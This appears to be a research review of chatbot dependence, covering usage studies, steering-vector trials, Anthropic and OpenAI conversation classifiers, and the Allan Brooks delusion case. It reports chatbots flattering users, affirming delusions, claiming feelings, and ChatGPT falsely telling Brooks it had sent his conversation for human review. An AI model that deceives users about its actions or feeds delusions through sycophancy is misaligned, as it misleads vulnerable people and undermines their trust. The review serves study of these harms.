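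The amount of time people had reported spending with AI each day made almost no difference to how much they benefited from stopping (a coefficient of 0.002). If hours caused the loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. On that view, someone who has asked ChatGPT about everything for three years, a few minutes at a time, might have more to regain than someone who started last month and uses it all evening.

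The comparison is limited because participants estimated their own daily use, which could obscure any real link. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who felt unable to manage without a chatbot would probably have refused. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group (26% against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers accounted for this.

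### What a heavy user's hours can tell

Heavy use is only weak evidence of dependence by itself. Suppose a hypothetical product has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are heavy users, and that 10% of the heavy users are dependent, compared with 3% of everyone else. Heavy users would be more than three times as likely to be dependent, but a company that checked only them would miss 270 of the 370 dependent users.

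The number of hours also doesn't show why a person became a heavy user. Someone whose use jumps from twenty minutes to three hours after a divorce may be talking to the chatbot because the divorce left them lonely. Three months later, the same person may be turning down invitations because the chatbot is easier company. Loneliness came first and the chatbot then made it worse, but the usage log shows three hours a day in both periods. Telling the two periods apart would require knowing what the person was using the chatbot for and whether they still saw their friends.

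## Does what people seek from a chatbot predict trouble better than how much they use it?

Suh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of purpose and amount of use as warning signs. They asked 114 US adults in August 2024 why they used AI, then measured the same people's problematic use in August 2025.

### The five-week study that came first

All 114 people had taken part in an earlier experiment. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. They could discuss a struggle, work through stress, ask about a difficult social situation, describe a symptom or try to befriend the chatbot. Another 60 people kept using the internet and AI as usual.

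Each week, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt attached to the AI. Ratings rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, a difference of 33 percentage points, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 64. By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed they felt attached. One had told ChatGPT things their close friends did not know, and cried when saying goodbye to it.

Dependence did not follow the same pattern. Chandra and colleagues asked about five symptoms (over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control) and found no significant difference between the groups in how these changed. About 15% of each group had at least one symptom at the end. So someone can grow fond of a chatbot within weeks without reporting that they have lost control of their use.

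The "attachment" score also came from a single statement, so it means less than the word suggests. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but concluded that the studies did not show attachment in the full psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

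Withdrawal scores rose more among people who had already used AI more than once a week than among the rest, by about half a point on a four-point scale, while their attachment rose less. Frequent use and emotional attachment may therefore lead to different kinds of dependence. But Chandra and colleagues tested many subgroups in a small sample, so this result needs repeating.

### Motives and problematic use a year later

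Suh and colleagues distinguished four motives for using AI: instrumental (such as finding information and learning), entertainment (having fun), social (such as relieving loneliness), and escape (avoiding stress or responsibilities). Participants answered three questions about each motive, and the researchers averaged the four scores into a measure of overall motivation.

At the follow-up, participants completed a ten-item version of the problematic-use scale, scored as an average from 1 to 5. All four motives predicted higher scores. People who had reported any wish to escape scored about half a point higher than people who had reported none, and the gap for social motives was similar.

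The researchers could not show that one motive was riskier than another. When they entered all four motives into the same model, none had a significant separate link to trouble, because people who scored high on one often scored high on the others. The clearest predictor was how strongly people were drawn to AI overall, which is not quite the same as what they wanted from it.

Overall motivation was still more strongly correlated with problematic use than frequency of use was. The correlation was 0.55 for motivation, measured a year before problematic use, and 0.44 for frequency, which participants reported in the same survey as problematic use. The year's gap put motivation at a disadvantage, but it had the advantage of being measured with 12 questions rather than one. Taken separately, the four motives had correlations of 0.31 to 0.51, so some were no more strongly correlated with problematic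 use than frequency was.

Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025, so their study does not establish that motivation came before it. A participant who was strongly drawn to AI in 2024 may already have been struggling to control their use. In that case, motivation could be a useful warning sign without being a cause.

### How mediation analysis works

Suh and colleagues next asked why motivated people reported more problematic use. They might use AI more often or use it for different things. The researchers compared these explanations using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things could run through a third, called the mediator.

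One mediator was emotional purpose, measured by participants' ratings of how far they used AI "to overcome certain difficulties" and "to manage my feelings". The calculation for overall motivation has five steps. Each result is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread.

1. Estimate the whole link. People one standard deviation higher in motivation scored 0.54 higher on problematic use.
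2. Estimate the link from motivation to the mediator. The same people scored 0.58 higher on emotional purpose.
3. Estimate the link from the mediator to the outcome among people with equal motivation. Those one standard deviation higher in emotional purpose scored 0.55 higher on problematic use.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3. The answer, 0.58 × 0.55 = 0.32, is the indirect effect.
5. Subtract it from the whole link. The remaining 0.22 is the direct effect, which emotional purpose does not account for.

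With frequency as the mediator, the indirect effect was only 0.10 (0.33 × 0.29), which left a direct effect of 0.44. The researchers then randomly resampled their participants 1,000 times and repeated the calculation on each sample. The 95% intervals for the indirect effects were 0.21 to 0.44 for emotional purpose and 0.04 to 0.16 for frequency.

The table gives the results for each motive. The shares are the indirect effect divided by the whole link.

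| Motive in 2024 | Indirect effect through emotional purpose | Share of the whole link | Indirect effect through frequency | Share of the whole link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.32 | 60% | 0.10 | 18% |
| Social | 0.37 | 77% | 0.10 | 22% |
| Escape | 0.24 | 52% | 0.08 | 17% |
| Entertainment | 0.24 | 57% | 0.08 | 19% |
| Instrumental | 0.28 | 94% | 0.12 | 39% |

The shares of the link can add up to more than 100% because each is calculated separately, and people who use AI often also tend to use it for more things. For instrumental motives, emotional purpose and frequency together accounted for 133%, and using AI for practical tasks accounted for another 47%. Suh and colleagues consider the percentages unstable in a sample this small and use them only to rank the mediators.

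Putting all the mediators in one model avoids this double counting. In that model, the indirect effect of overall motivation was 0.28 through emotional purpose and 0.05 through frequency. The indirect effect through practical use was no longer significant.

The instrumental row is the most surprising, because emotional purpose accounted for almost all of the link between practical motives and problematic use. Suh and colleagues suggest that the risk comes from a shift towards emotional use, as when someone who began with work emails later brings the chatbot their worries. But they asked about purpose only in 2025, so they did not observe any shift. These participants may have been discussing their feelings with AI all along, since people with practical motives often had social ones too.

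### Does the comparison favour emotional purpose?

Mediation analysis assumes an order of events but can't test it. Participants reported their emotional purpose and problematic use in the same survey. A student who can't stop using a chatbot at night might fall behind and start asking it for comfort about failing. The problematic use would then have led to the emotional use, but the calculation would give the same result. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe associations and can't establish a sequence.

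The 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues offers a limited test of whether emotional use causes problematic use. If it does, the people asked to discuss personal matters every day might have scored higher on problematic use a year later. They averaged 1.68, against 1.52 for the comparison group, not a significant difference. But five weeks of assigned conversations may be too little to have a lasting effect, and with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

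The questions also overlap. One item on the problematic-use scale asks about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it "to manage my feelings". Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, which would strengthen the link even if their use wasn't a problem. But this overlap explains little of the result, because the indirect effects through emotional purpose were still between 0.22 and 0.35 when Suh and colleagues repeated the analysis without that item.

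The two sets of questions also overlap in a subtler way, because participants answered both on the same scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some people agree more readily than others, or are more willing to admit to personal matters, which would raise both scores. The frequency question had different answer options, so these habits would have raised its scores less.

"To overcome certain difficulties" is also vague. Marek, the programmer, could agree with it while thinking of a difficult bug. But the results held when the researchers used either statement alone, which is reassuring because few people would think "to manage my feelings" was about software.

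The measure of frequency was weaker. Participants rated how often they used each of 13 AI products, from "never" to "multiple times per day", and the researchers kept only the highest rating. Marek, who uses a chatbot for six hours a day, and Joan, who uses one for twenty minutes, would both get the top score if Joan spread her requests over the day. The study therefore compares emotional purpose with how often people open a chatbot, and doesn't show how either compares with hours of use.

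Random error in the frequency answers would also have weakened their correlation with problematic use. If random error made up half of the variation in those answers, a perfect measure of frequency would have had a correlation of about 0.62 instead of 0.44 (0.44 ÷ √0.5). The same correction, using the study's reliability estimate of 0.77, raises the correlation for emotional purpose from 0.69 to 0.79. On these assumptions, emotional purpose still has the stronger correlation, but the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17.

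The main limitation is that hardly anyone in the sample had a serious problem. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody's average reached "somewhat agree". More than three-quarters averaged below "somewhat disagree", so most of the variation was between people who disagreed with the statements strongly and people who disagreed mildly. The 35 people who did not return for the follow-up were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74% versus 47%). Suh and colleagues say that their estimates cannot describe people whose use becomes severe.

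Frequency of use was still a useful signal, even though it was measured poorly. It predicted problematic use on its own, and still did among people with equal motivation. In the model with all the mediators, its indirect effect was small but statistically significant. For a company that has only usage logs, these results are a reason to keep the logs and add information about why people use the chatbot.

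### When frequency does better

Another survey, by Milton and colleagues, asked young adults some of the same questions. Feeling dependent on chatbots correlated more strongly with frequency of use (0.53) than with using chatbots "to manage my feelings" (0.35). Its correlation with wanting to improve one's abilities was 0.37, about the same as for managing feelings.

The two surveys may disagree because they measured different outcomes. Someone who often uses a chatbot for many purposes, such as assignments, recipes and emails, may well come to feel dependent on it. The problematic-use scale instead covers lost sleep, neglected tasks and concealment. Age could also matter, since few of the young adults used chatbots to manage their feelings, while most of Suh and colleagues' participants were over 35.

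Practical use can also increase loneliness. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after they could use it again, though most had used it for practical tasks. Loneliness differs from problematic use, but a company that monitored only emotional conversations would miss this effect.

### Changing how a model behaves

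Surveys of users don't account for differences in how chatbots behave, although one chatbot may claim to have missed the user while another only answers the question. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied this behaviour in two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

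The researchers wanted to vary how "relationship-seeking" a model was, much as a drug trial varies the dose. At the high end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At the low end, it was cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues made a model warmer or more distant by altering its internal calculations rather than by giving it written instructions, which users can often persuade a model to ignore. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. The researchers used about 16,000 example pairs, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one, to find a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 model made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made distant ones more likely.

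The researchers made five versions of the model by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a separate test, simulated users asked the model to change its manner partway through a conversation. Strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

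### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes and no longer enjoy them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting once a week, by asking how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

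In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and grown to like the others more. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

Sadness at the end of the week was six points higher on average with relationship-seeking models, and it rose faster with them over the month. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

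Growing attachment alongside fading excitement can be healthy, as it is in many good marriages. But Kirk and colleagues argue that a good relationship also brings a growing sense of being understood. In the trial, that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week on average, and by more with relationship-seeking models.

Some participants' answers to the weekly question may have reflected sadness at losing the routine or the pay, which was £12 an hour. This could explain part of the rise in every group, but it can't easily explain the difference between warm and cold models, because everyone earned the same rate.

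Besides collecting ratings, the researchers told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, although people had not been randomly assigned between the two trials.

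The goodbyes are weaker evidence about the effect of the model's manner, since a goodbye can be a courtesy as well as a sign of attachment. People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately relationship-seeking models, but many also said goodbye to the coldest model, so the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between warm and cold models overall.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants into four groups by whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

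| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They describe the last group, 23% of users, as showing signals of dependency formation. Users were sorted by the direction of change, so this group would include someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly. Being in the group therefore does not mean that a user became dependent.

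Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The difference was one more person for every 11 when comparing people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

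### Why the warmest model was not the most attaching

More warmth did not always produce more attachment, which peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5 and was lower at 1, the warmest setting. The same pattern held for how engaging people found the model, how far they saw it as a friend and how much they wanted AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme displays of emotion, or claims to have lived a human life, put people off.

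Because of this curve, making an excessively warm model a little more restrained could increase attachment, if it moved the model from 1 towards 0.5. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was at about 0.28 on their scale, between the unsteered model and the peak. This position is approximate because an automated rater placed the models on the scale.

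The setting changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37% when the researchers steered the model strongly away from relationships (−1.5) to 89% when they steered it strongly towards them (1.5). The trials used a narrower range, but the warmer models probably also agreed with people more. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from approval rather than warmth, and the trials can't separate the two.

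### The effect of the topic

The trials also test the effect of purpose, which the year-long survey could not. Participants did not choose between emotional and political conversations, and the planned sessions were equally long, so neither motives nor time spent can easily explain differences between the groups. The table gives the average differences in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding model | Emotional compared with political topics |
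|---|---|---|
| Finding the model likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Finding the model helpful | No significant difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Emotional topics had a larger effect on reliance than the model's manner did, and the effect grew from about seven points in the first week to ten in the fourth. This supports Suh and colleagues' view that emotional use matters separately from the amount of use. But the reliance score combined wanting to talk to the AI between sessions with using its information or acting on its advice. A person who discusses a quarrel with a sister will have more advice to act on than one who debates policy, so some of the difference comes from how reliance was measured.

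People who spent a month discussing personal matters with a chatbot became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even though they had not chosen the topic. What someone seeks from a chatbot therefore depends partly on their earlier conversations with one. A single session had no significant effect on this inclination a month later.

### Attachment without a gain in well-being

People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit faded over the month. By the end, emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, did not differ between users of the two kinds of model (difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Loneliness and social contact did not differ significantly either.

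Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the single-session trial, those who discussed politics for a month had improved a little, while those who discussed their feelings had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations more likely failed to provide a benefit than caused direct harm, though the comparison with the single-session trial was not randomised.

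Warm models increased signs of dependence but did not measurably worsen well-being on average. Four weeks of short conversations may be too brief for harm to appear, and the average could hide a few people who did badly. Everyone in the trial used AI, so it could not show how they would have fared without it. The French experiment, which had a control group, did find an increase in loneliness.

### The model's part in dependence

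Some evidence suggests that dependence is partly a trait of the user. In Suh and colleagues' study, people who were more strongly drawn to AI than others in 2024 generally still were a year later (a correlation of 0.75). Lonely or anxious people may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot for comfort. If traits were the whole explanation, a company could do little except identify vulnerable people and monitor them.

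Differences between users do not fully explain how they respond to a chatbot. The trial by Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each version of a model, so every group had a similar mix of lonely, anxious and contented people. The groups still differed in how sad they felt when conversations ended, because the researchers had changed how the model behaved. But in the OpenAI and MIT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the assigned voices and topics made no significant difference to emotional dependence.

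The six-point difference in sadness is modest, and we can learn little from it about severe cases. Still, it means that dependence can rise among a company's users for reasons other than a change in the users. Suppose Joan's habits stay the same, but an update makes her chatbot warmer and more approving. She might come to need its approval more, even though she still spends twenty minutes a day on it and asks the same questions. A record of her time and motives would look the same as before, so the company would have to examine its model's replies to find the cause.

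## Can dependence be detected from conversations?

Joan's conversations could show what her usage log can't, but companies have far too many conversations for people to read. Anthropic and OpenAI have used language models to search them for signs of dependence. The results give a rough idea of how common the signs are, but identifying which users are dependent is much harder.

### How Anthropic classified 1.5 million conversations

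Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user worse off by distorting their beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work (reality distortion). It might lead them to put salary above the creative work they care about more (value judgement distortion). Or it might write a cover letter that hides their real motives, and they might send it unchanged (action distortion).

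The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make distortion more likely: attachment, authority projection, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis. The first three are closest to dependence on the model.

The analysis had four steps:

1. **Screening.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%.
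2. **Rating.** Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.
3. **Description.** Opus wrote short summaries of the behaviour behind the ratings.
4. **Grouping.** Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group using illustrative quotes instead of users' exact words. The researchers could study these descriptions without reading the conversations.

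The meaning of each rating depends on its written definition. On the action scale, a mild case might be a user asking "should I send this now?" In a moderate case, the user typically asks Claude what to do at least three times in one conversation. In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". One-level errors also matter because the main results count only severe cases. Since only one person rated the conversations, the check didn't measure how often two people would agree.

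In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step wrongly removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

### How often the signs appeared

| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
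| Action distortion potential | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These are approximate shares of conversations. Even the rarer signs would appear in many conversations on a large service. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,500 would mean 40,000 with severe reliance.

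Authority projection is the only scale on which severe cases are not rarer than moderate ones. Judging by the group descriptions, one reason seems to be that the classifier flagged some conversations for containing the word "master", whatever the relationship between the user and Claude. Some flagged users had told Claude to call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the scale is meant to measure. In another group, 15 to 20 cases involved phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in Claude's replies.

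Errors like these matter most when true cases are rare. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,500 as severely reliant, it would produce the reported rate even if there were no true cases. Fifty hand-rated conversations are too few to rule out such a small error rate. But the descriptions make it hard to believe that all the cases are errors. In one group, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limits.

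Users in some of the groups resemble Joan. In one group, users kept coming back to ask versions of "does he care?" and "should I message?" after Claude had already answered. Many admitted they were using Claude as a crutch, but most also mentioned friends, partners or therapists. In another group, users described Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, and some used it for up to eight hours a day. About half of them called the pattern a problem and continued anyway.

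Distortion potential was generally more common in conversations rated higher on the amplifying factors. So were signs of actual distortion, especially where users were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This supports using dependence as a warning sign, but part of the link comes from the method. The same model rated the amplifying factors and the distortion from the same text, and their definitions overlap. The study's example of severe value judgement distortion is a user telling Claude "I only trust your ethical guidance", which could also count as authority projection.

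Signs of actual distortion were rarer. Opus classified 0.048% of conversations as ones where the user had apparently adopted a false belief, and 0.018% as ones where the user had acted inconsistently with their values.

### Trends and user ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe distortion potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The growing share of conversations on personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

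The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss private matters. The mix of people sending ratings may also have changed. If newer models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, users will send fewer complaints about failed tasks, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback. The trend is therefore weak evidence that dependence is growing among Claude's users as a whole.

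Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgements or advice, often with regret, but it stayed above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of the users with false beliefs.

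Ratings also affect training, because companies use models that predict people's preferences to decide which replies to encourage. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts, using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies. Choosing replies this way neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that took over the user's judgement. Training a chatbot to give replies that people prefer may therefore not be enough to eliminate such replies.

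### A conversation is only part of a person's use

The study's main limitation is that it rated each conversation without linking it to the same person's other conversations. Anthropic describes its data as "snapshots" that cannot directly confirm harm.

Rating each conversation separately can hide a pattern like Joan's. If she opens a new chat for every message to her partner, each chat contains a single "should I send this?" and might be rated mild. The same requests in one long chat could be rated moderate. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users instead of single conversations.

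The rates also don't measure what share of people are dependent. A thousand conversations with severe reliance might come from a thousand people, or from 50 people who each had 20 such conversations that week.

### OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Pulitzer Center, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

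OpenAI says its guidelines distinguish healthy engagement from concerning use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment is close to emotional dependence, but "potentially heightened" attachment sounds like a less strict standard. The definition also leaves out people who depend on ChatGPT for their beliefs without feeling attached to it.

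The gap between the two percentages suggests that the signs of attachment are scattered. If the flagged users sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would show attachment, and the share would be lower if they sent more than average. A classifier that checked one of their messages at random would usually miss the attachment.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Two people who each labelled half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Because the clinicians judged replies and not users, their agreement does not show how well they, or OpenAI's software, can tell which users are dependent.

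The company then retrained the model to encourage contact with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user says that they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT replies that it wants to add to the good things people give them, not replace them. OpenAI reports three results for emotional reliance:

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines |
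| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesirable replies |
| Automated ratings on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous version of GPT-5 | 97% of replies met the guidelines, up from 50% |

The results differ partly because the tests used different conversations and older models. All three suggest that the replies improved, and the clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they didn't come from OpenAI's own software. But none of the tests measured whether users became less dependent, and a person may read that they deserve human company and carry on as before.

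OpenAI also chose which results to publish. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's next detailed account, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others but gave no new figure for emotional reliance.

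### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when it is used to detect something rare. Suppose a service has a million users and 1,500 of them are dependent. That rate matches OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, though that figure is an estimate from imperfect software.

One option is to flag the tenth of users who spend the most time on the service, which would be 100,000 people. Even if they included all 1,500 dependent users, only 1.5% of the flags would be correct.

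Another option is a classifier that reads conversations. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 dependent users. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About 12% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

| | Heaviest tenth by time | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100,000 | 11,335 |
| Dependent users found | At most 1,500 | 1,350 |
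| False alarms | At least 98,500 | 9,985 |
| Precision | At most 1.5% | About 12% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the time rule, which flags almost nine times as many people. A stricter time rule could flag only the 11,335 heaviest users. If they were five times as likely as the average user to be dependent, the rule would flag about 85 dependent users, and its precision would still be below 1%.

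A company could also combine the two signals by running the classifier only on the heaviest tenth of users. Suppose that group contains 900 of the dependent users and that the classifier is as accurate there as elsewhere. It would correctly flag 810 people and wrongly flag 991, so its precision would rise to 45%. But it would miss 690 dependent users, including anyone like Joan who spends little time on the service.

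OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Doctors usually deal with this by running a second test. For a chatbot company, the second test might mean having a person read a user's private conversations.

### Which signal would have fired first for Allan Brooks?

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reconstructs his case, which shows how warning signs can appear over time. Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

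| Date in May 2025 | What happened | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Within 36 messages of a question about pi, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had "pierced the veil". He asked whether he sounded delusional, and it said no. | Flattery |
| 7–8 May | After talking past midnight, he resumed early the next day and soon became obsessed. | Time, depending on the limit |
| 15 May | He warned security agencies that his theory could break modern encryption. | Acting on a false belief |
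| About 17–18 May | He was using ChatGPT for more than ten hours a day, barely eating, and trusting it over his brother. | Time and dependence |
| 24 May | Google's Gemini chatbot told him that the chance of such a discovery was close to zero, and the delusion broke. | |

With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed his transcripts, which run to more than a million words, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

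A classifier for flattery could therefore have flagged Brooks's conversation on the first evening. A time limit might have flagged it that night or within a few days, and certainly would have once he reached ten hours a day. It is hardest to tell when he became dependent, but that probably happened last. During the first week he kept doubting ChatGPT and looking for other opinions, so he did not yet rely on it alone to decide what to believe. By the time he trusted it over his brother, he had already contacted the security agencies.

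This is a reason not to rely on dependence alone as an early warning. But the earlier signals would have been harder to interpret. A programmer like Marek could also spend ten hours a day using a chatbot, and ChatGPT flatters many people who never become deluded. Adler's results don't include the same percentages for ordinary users, so we can't tell from them how many false alarms a rule based on flattery would produce.

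Brooks's own questions might have been a better clue. During the three weeks, he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy, and he accepted its reassurance each time, at least for a while. Sharma and colleagues found the same question among Claude users who believed that others were persecuting them. Repeated questions, alongside growing claims and constant agreement, are more worrying than a single one, which may be a joke.

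A test on artificial conversations also suggests that software could catch attachment early. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a language model checked 30 dialogues for signs of one-sided emotional relationships and sometimes found them in the user's first message. But Claude wrote all the dialogues. Real users may reveal less, and such relationships would be far less common on a real service than in the test.

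Gemini's role in the case suggests that a detector should be separate from the chatbot it monitors. *The New York Times*, in a passage reproduced by Longreads, explained that Gemini could recognise the delusion because it was given the whole scenario at once, while ChatGPT had built it up with Brooks piece by piece. But separation alone wasn't enough, because when Brooks had asked Gemini more leading questions a week earlier, it said he would be comparable to Einstein if his theory was viable.

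*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) found that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI, it claimed to have sent the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Brooks then wrote to the company himself, and an early reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. A direct report from a user is much stronger evidence of harm than a classifier's score and does not intrude on privacy, but it is useful only if somebody acts on it.

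### Chat logs from 19 users who reported harm

Brooks's case is one of several. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers knew of at least 17 people who had fallen into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. Stanford HAI describes the usual pattern, in which a person offers a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea and the chatbot encourages it without the resistance a friend or therapist would provide.

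*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from chat logs shared by 19 people or their families. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers defined 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check every message.

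More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The chatbots implied in 21% of messages that they had feelings or consciousness, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Every user treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship towards it. A record of time spent chatting would not show that one user began by asking for career advice, later used the chatbot as a main place to work through their life, and then started planning a wedding with one of its characters.

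Usage varied widely. The largest log had 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day, counting both sides of the conversation. Another had 5,677 over 882 days, or about six a day. A rule based on average use could flag the first person and miss the second, although a rule that looked for sudden bursts might flag both. The smallest log had 125 messages, but participants may not have shared everything.

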